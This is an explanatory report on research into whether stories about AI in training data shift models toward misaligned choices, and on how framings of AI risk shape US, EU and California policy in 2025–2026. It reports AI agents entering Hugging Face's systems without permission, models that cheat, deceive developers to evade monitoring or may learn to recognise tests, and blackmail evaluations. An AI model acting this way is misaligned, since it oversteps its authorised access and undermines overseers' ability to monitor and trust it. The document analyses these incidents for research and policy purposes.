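The model with the dark stories chose the misaligned option 51% of the time. Choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so the model showed almost no preference for either. The dark stories apparently removed a slight preference for good behaviour, but they had no effect on the other questions. The good stories had a much larger effect, which extended to the other questions.

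The results for the second model are better evidence that existing text about AI does some harm, because removing that text lowered the rate in both columns. But the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as text about evil machines, so we can't tell from this result how much of the harm came from fiction.

All four models then received the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34% of the time and the model trained on good stories 9%. But the model trained on dark stories now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the early training data contains plenty of it. Dark stories introduced only late in pre-training could leave a lasting increase in bad behaviour.

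Each version had only one full training run, and choosing between two written answers is very different from working as an agent. The further training also left out the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers now use.

OpenAI researchers added that missing step in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. They made three versions of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. They trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and the third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks.

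On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually led to similar behaviour, and both models did at least as well as the one given neither. The good documents gave better results on a blackmail test, but the bad ones gave better results on a test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

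This is strong evidence against the idea that a model becomes whatever it reads about. OpenAI tentatively suggests that both sets of documents drew the model's attention to alignment, which made good behaviour easier to learn. The company calls the results preliminary. It gave the models no safety training, used far less of the material than Tice and colleagues did in their full training runs, and couldn't rule out that the documents had taught the models to recognise tests.

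OpenAI's result is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's success with admirable characters. The difference may be due to the kind of text used, since OpenAI's documents described an AI system choosing between two actions, whereas Anthropic's also set out the values behind such choices. But each company tested its own models with its own methods, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of text on the same model.

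These experiments give novelists and safety researchers little reason to stop writing about dangerous machines for fear that a model will read the result. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI helped much less than adding good examples, many of which described an AI system that considered doing something harmful and decided against it. One reader of the paper on LessWrong also guessed that removing the discussion would make models worse in other, less direct ways. If stories do shape models, developers can leave *R.U.R.* and *AI 2027* in the training data and add more stories in which a machine could do similar harm but chooses not to.

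## How the two framings enter law and policy

To prevent a disaster, legislators have to decide who should do something differently. Lawmakers who blame a criminal will probably create a new offence, while those who blame an untested product will write a testing rule. Lawmakers who mainly fear that a foreign rival will get ahead may repeal that rule. The way people describe AI's dangers and benefits could therefore shape the law well before anyone knows which scenario will happen.

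### Three stories and the remedies they suggest

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three groups that compete to define the risks of AI. They read one manifesto-style text from each group and ask what future it describes, who wins and loses in that future, how technology fits into history, and how much people can still change.

The first group fears human extinction. MIRI's *The Problem*, which represents this group, describes a danger that arises without malice. It blames machines whose goals would differ from people's, and laboratories that don't take this seriously enough. Central control then looks like the natural remedy, including an international agreement to halt or strictly limit AI development and an "off switch" for emergencies.

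Accelerationists want AI to advance as fast as possible. Their text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes there is no material problem that "cannot be solved with more technology". He blames stagnation, fear and regulators for holding back progress. If the worst harm is lost progress, the obvious remedy is to remove rules.

Critics of AI's present harms focus on surveillance, exploited workers and biased decisions. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which represents these critics, blames these harms on unequal power. It wants technology to be accountable to the communities it affects, and people to be able to refuse a harmful system even if it works.

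This grouping is useful, but it rests on one text per group, and many people belong to more than one. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three groups treat AI's course as largely fixed, and that this narrows the options governments consider. That description fits MIRI poorly, since MIRI's prediction depends on nobody stopping the technology. It fits DAIR's text no better, because Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves say that DAIR imagines AI as something people can reshape or reject. Finding an idea in a manifesto also doesn't show that any official acted on it, so the sequence of decisions since 2023 is better evidence of influence on policy.

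### From extinction to opportunity

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the chance of AI wiping out humanity should be "a global priority", like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The statement doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction or how to prevent it, which helps explain how people who disagreed about both could sign it.

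That November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, wording that covered both misuse and accidents. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test such models. President Biden had just ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the US government.

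The next big change of tone came at the Paris summit in February 2025. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the other delegations that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (the AISI whose tests of cheating models appear earlier), and its ministers stressed crime, cyberattacks and weapons.

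The US government then described AI as a race. Its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is titled "Winning the Race". In November, the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) placed America "in a race for global technology dominance". In December, the White House's order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised "dominance across many domains" and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

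Describing AI development as a race between countries combines the two framings. In this account, AI brings prosperity if the right country wins and danger if the wrong one does, so any rule that slows one's own country seems dangerous too. This makes it easy to overlook the possibility that both countries could build something neither can control.

### Caution without compulsion in 2026

The race framing still dominated in early 2026. In February the White House told Utah's senators that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill on AI safety written by a member of its own party. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. The bill had cleared a House committee without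 dissent, but it failed in the Senate.

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but also says that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". It sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before releasing it to other trusted partners. It states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

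The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and in September Amodei called for the industry to coordinate its speed. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Arnold & Porter's analysis *What's In A Name?* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone else. The whole accord is voluntary, although the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

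Amodei said at the White House that day that "we can win safely", according to Zee News' *Trump forms ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to secure US lead in next-generation AI*. This is compatible with his call for a coordinated pace, but the two statements come from different news stories, and the accord's four layers contain nothing about pace.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force of four senior officials to coordinate policy. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Officials met the accord's signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December,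 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

In late September, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which differ mainly in that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI". According to the US Treasury secretary, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from their talks includes this agreement. It may therefore be hard to hold either leader to it.

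The outlook changed again on 3 November, when Democrats won at least a 259–173 majority in the US House of Representatives and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, the result doesn't distinguish voters angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills from those who feared extinction.

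### Matching the remedy to the cause

These measures address different causes of harm, and only some of them depend on anyone's state of mind.

| Cause of harm | Remedy | Example | Must somebody prove intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Criminal law | US laws on hacking and wire fraud | Yes |
| Misuse | Limits on access | Early release to trusted partners under the June order | No |
| Mistakes and misalignment | Testing and audits | EU AI Act, White House accord | No, though some EU fines need intent or negligence |
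| Mistakes and misalignment | Incident reporting | California's SB 53, Utah's failed HB 286 | No |
| Mistakes and misalignment | Liability | California's AB 316 | No, negligence or a defective product can be enough |
| Structural risk | Agreements among competitors | US–China incident channel | No |

The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. This suits cases against ShinyHunters and other criminals who choose a victim, but it would be hard to apply to the year's best-known break-in, in which OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The main federal hacking law is aimed at people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. The agents, which can't be charged, chose the target themselves, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

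California has gone further than most places in writing rules for harm that nobody intended. SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A model could cause such an incident by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Because murder requires a particular state of mind, a court might still have to decide what it would mean for a model to have one.

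The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face by 700 agents injured nobody. The attack might qualify under another heading, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around monitoring, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law is meant to warn the state about dangerous AI, but it might not have required a report of this attack.

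A second California law, AB 316, closes a gap that worried legal scholars studying hard AI crimes, at least in civil cases. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer avoid liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to show that the defendant was at fault or sold a defective product.

The EU AI Act regulates systems mainly by what people use them for. A program that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan counts as high-risk, and once those rules apply, its provider will have to test it, keep records and report serious incidents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, including testing for dangerous abilities. None of these duties depends on malice. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models for breaking the rules "intentionally or negligently",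 and the act's ban on manipulative AI can apply even if the provider did not intend the harm.

The tools are much weaker against structural risk. In the example of two laboratories in a race, a promise to be careful changed little unless each could see immediately when the other broke it. The accord does not make this possible, because its auditors report to each company's own board, so Google would not necessarily learn that Meta had neglected safety. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing is worth having because it might keep a malfunction from being mistaken for an attack, but it gives neither country a way to check how fast the other is developing AI.

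The accord can have legal consequences. Arnold & Porter warn that a company that breaks its public promises could face a claim for deceptive practices, or an SEC action if it has misled investors. Courts and insurers may also come to treat the four layers as standard practice for a careful company. A court could then find a developer negligent for lacking an outside auditor, even if the developer never signed the accord and Congress passed no law.

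### Do the framings drive policy?

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that stories about AI narrow what governments will consider. Policy decisions may instead be driven by incidents, money and rivalry between countries, with officials picking a story afterwards to explain them. Speeches would match policies under either explanation, so the useful cases for telling the two apart are those where the speeches changed but the policies didn't, or the reverse.

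Trump's order of 29 September comes close to an experiment in framing, because it gives the technology a more flattering name but, for now, keeps the same legal definition. It requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The order imposes no duty on any company and alters no statute, and Arnold & Porter conclude that it changes very little in the immediate future.

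It could matter later, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, which could change what existing laws cover if Congress adopted it. It also makes an already confusing debate more confusing. When Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for Congress to "ban artificial superintelligence", she meant machines that far surpass people, but the executive branch's term "super intelligence" also includes programs that filter spam.

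Britain's AI Security Institute still studies harm without malice, although its change of name from "Safety" to "Security" seemed to signal a move from accidents to criminals. In 2026 it published some of the best evidence about models that cheat and act without permission when nobody has told them to.

The race framing is harder to reconcile with US policy on chip exports to China. In December 2025, the same month as the order promising dominance, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. Lau and colleagues report that this followed months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. A government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to let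 its rival buy these chips, but supporters argue that such sales help the US win by keeping Chinese firms dependent on American technology. Because the race framing can justify either allowing or banning the sales, it can't explain why the administration chose to allow them.

But members of both parties in Congress used the same rivalry with China to argue for tighter export controls. The administration could not easily dismiss the rivalry, because its own message had been about little but dominance.

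#### Before and after the July attack

If incidents drive policy, the attack on Hugging Face should have affected it, but several measures that might look like responses were already under way. On 4 August, less than three weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the White House convened OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to discuss rules for frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. But the June order had set a deadline of 1 August for its voluntary arrangement with developers, and that schedule alone could explain the meeting.

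The main bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, was also under way before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft in early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the bill on 23 July, three days after OpenAI made the link. International attention came earlier too. The G7 had already invited the heads of AI companies to meet its leaders, and the United Nations opened a dialogue among all 193 member states in Geneva on 6 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

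The content of the promises did change. The June order deals with people who use AI to hack, and with finding weaknesses in software before they do. The September accord commits companies to making sure that models themselves do not hack or get into technical systems in unintended ways. That closely matches what had happened in July and the incidents that Anthropic and AISI disclosed soon afterwards. In October the Super Intelligence Force asked for incident reports, and in November more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a group that plans to investigate AI malfunctions as they happen.

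The administration favoured voluntary arrangements and opposed licensing before the attack, and afterwards it still chose a voluntary accord. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to be careful". The attack apparently did not change his general outlook, which seems to have limited the remedies he would consider.

The largest change in a binding proposal followed the election. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, with Democrats about to take over the House, Trahan published an outline that would preserve stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their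 successors. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

The same five months also included new models, a summit with China and several other incidents, so nobody can isolate the effect of one attack. The evidence best fits a modest role for framing. Incidents put a problem on the agenda and supply its details, while elections and commercial pressure strongly influence whether anything binding follows. Framing affects which kinds of response seem reasonable to the people in charge. The experiment with state legislators is consistent with this, though it measured their attention rather than their votes.

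Comparisons between countries also suggest that framing alone does not determine policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The documents all presented AI as an inevitable and disruptive force, but the four countries developed different policies.

### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

It is odd for a company to sell a product that it warns might kill everyone. Critics offer two explanations, which are often confused with each other.

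A warning that a product could end the world may also work as marketing, because it implies that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes a related complaint from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos about the new name for AI. He said developers have "every interest in calling it super, hyper, superior and whatnot intelligence", and he considered the label "just marketing".

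The other is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Andreessen made this argument in 2023 by comparing AI safety to Prohibition in the United States, which sincere Baptists campaigned for and bootleggers grew rich from. In his account, the chief executives who ask for regulation are the bootleggers, because they want rules that keep competitors out.

The arithmetic behind the worry is sound. Suppose an outside audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion, but half for a start-up with $10 million. The way Washington has worked in 2026 adds to the concern. According to Nolan's report on the August meeting, smaller laboratories were unhappy with rules that the government was keeping private. Under the June order, the government and the developers also choose together which "trusted partners" get a powerful model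 early. Outsiders cannot tell whether they chose the partners who most needed it or the ones with the best connections.

But capture can't explain all the warnings, since many come from people with nothing to sell. Wiener published his in 1960, and MIRI wants to stop the industry. Companies have also fought rules that their own warnings seem to support. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill, although Altman had signed the extinction statement a year earlier. Anthropic cautiously supported it after it was amended. The governor vetoed it, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following year.

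Several of the proposed laws also count against the theory that large companies wanted regulation in order to crush small ones. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, far more than a typical start-up could afford. Utah's bill used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year. These bills are still compatible with the marketing explanation, which doesn't depend on any law being passed.

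A company can profit from a warning that is true, so its motive is weak evidence of whether the warning is accurate. Critics can check who would bear the cost of a particular rule, who wrote it, and whether outsiders can see how it works. On those tests, a published law with a size threshold looks much better than a private understanding with the six biggest firms.

### Does optimism lead to weak rules?

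People who think hopeful talk has left AI under-regulated can point to a consistent record. In March the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the proposal "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". In May Colorado replaced its AI law with a version that EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes both events. When Hugging Face's systems were breached in July, no federal law required developers to test frontier models before release.

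Colorado is a less clear example than it seems, because the state was facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the Justice Department when it rewrote the law. Optimism may have inspired the Justice Department's suit, but Colorado could have given in to the lawsuits without agreeing with the arguments behind them.

The industry's case against separate state laws doesn't depend on AI being harmless either. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. Some online safety laws, for example, require websites to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's warning that such conflicts cost small businesses most, and that some services might leave states where compliance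 is too difficult.

CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from an assumed rise in AI use. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the assumptions are CCIA's own. The estimate shows how a benign scenario can enter policy as a budget figure. A full calculation would have to subtract the costs of any additional fraud or accidents caused by faster adoption.

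Proposals framed optimistically have also lost some important votes. In July 2025, shortly before the White House published its plan for winning the AI race, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 of 1,134 AI bills that year. The Annenberg survey also showed that people who are hopeful about AI don't necessarily oppose regulation.

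"Under-regulation" also implies a standard for how much regulation is enough, and people who expect different futures don't share one. They have less reason to disagree about incident reporting, because it is a small burden on developers compared with a licence or a delay, and the reports would help to show which of them is right. At the panel Keith describes, Schruers, EPIC's director Alan Butler and Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, all agreed that AI needs more oversight but disagreed over who should write the rules. Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He plans to bring his bill back in the coming session.
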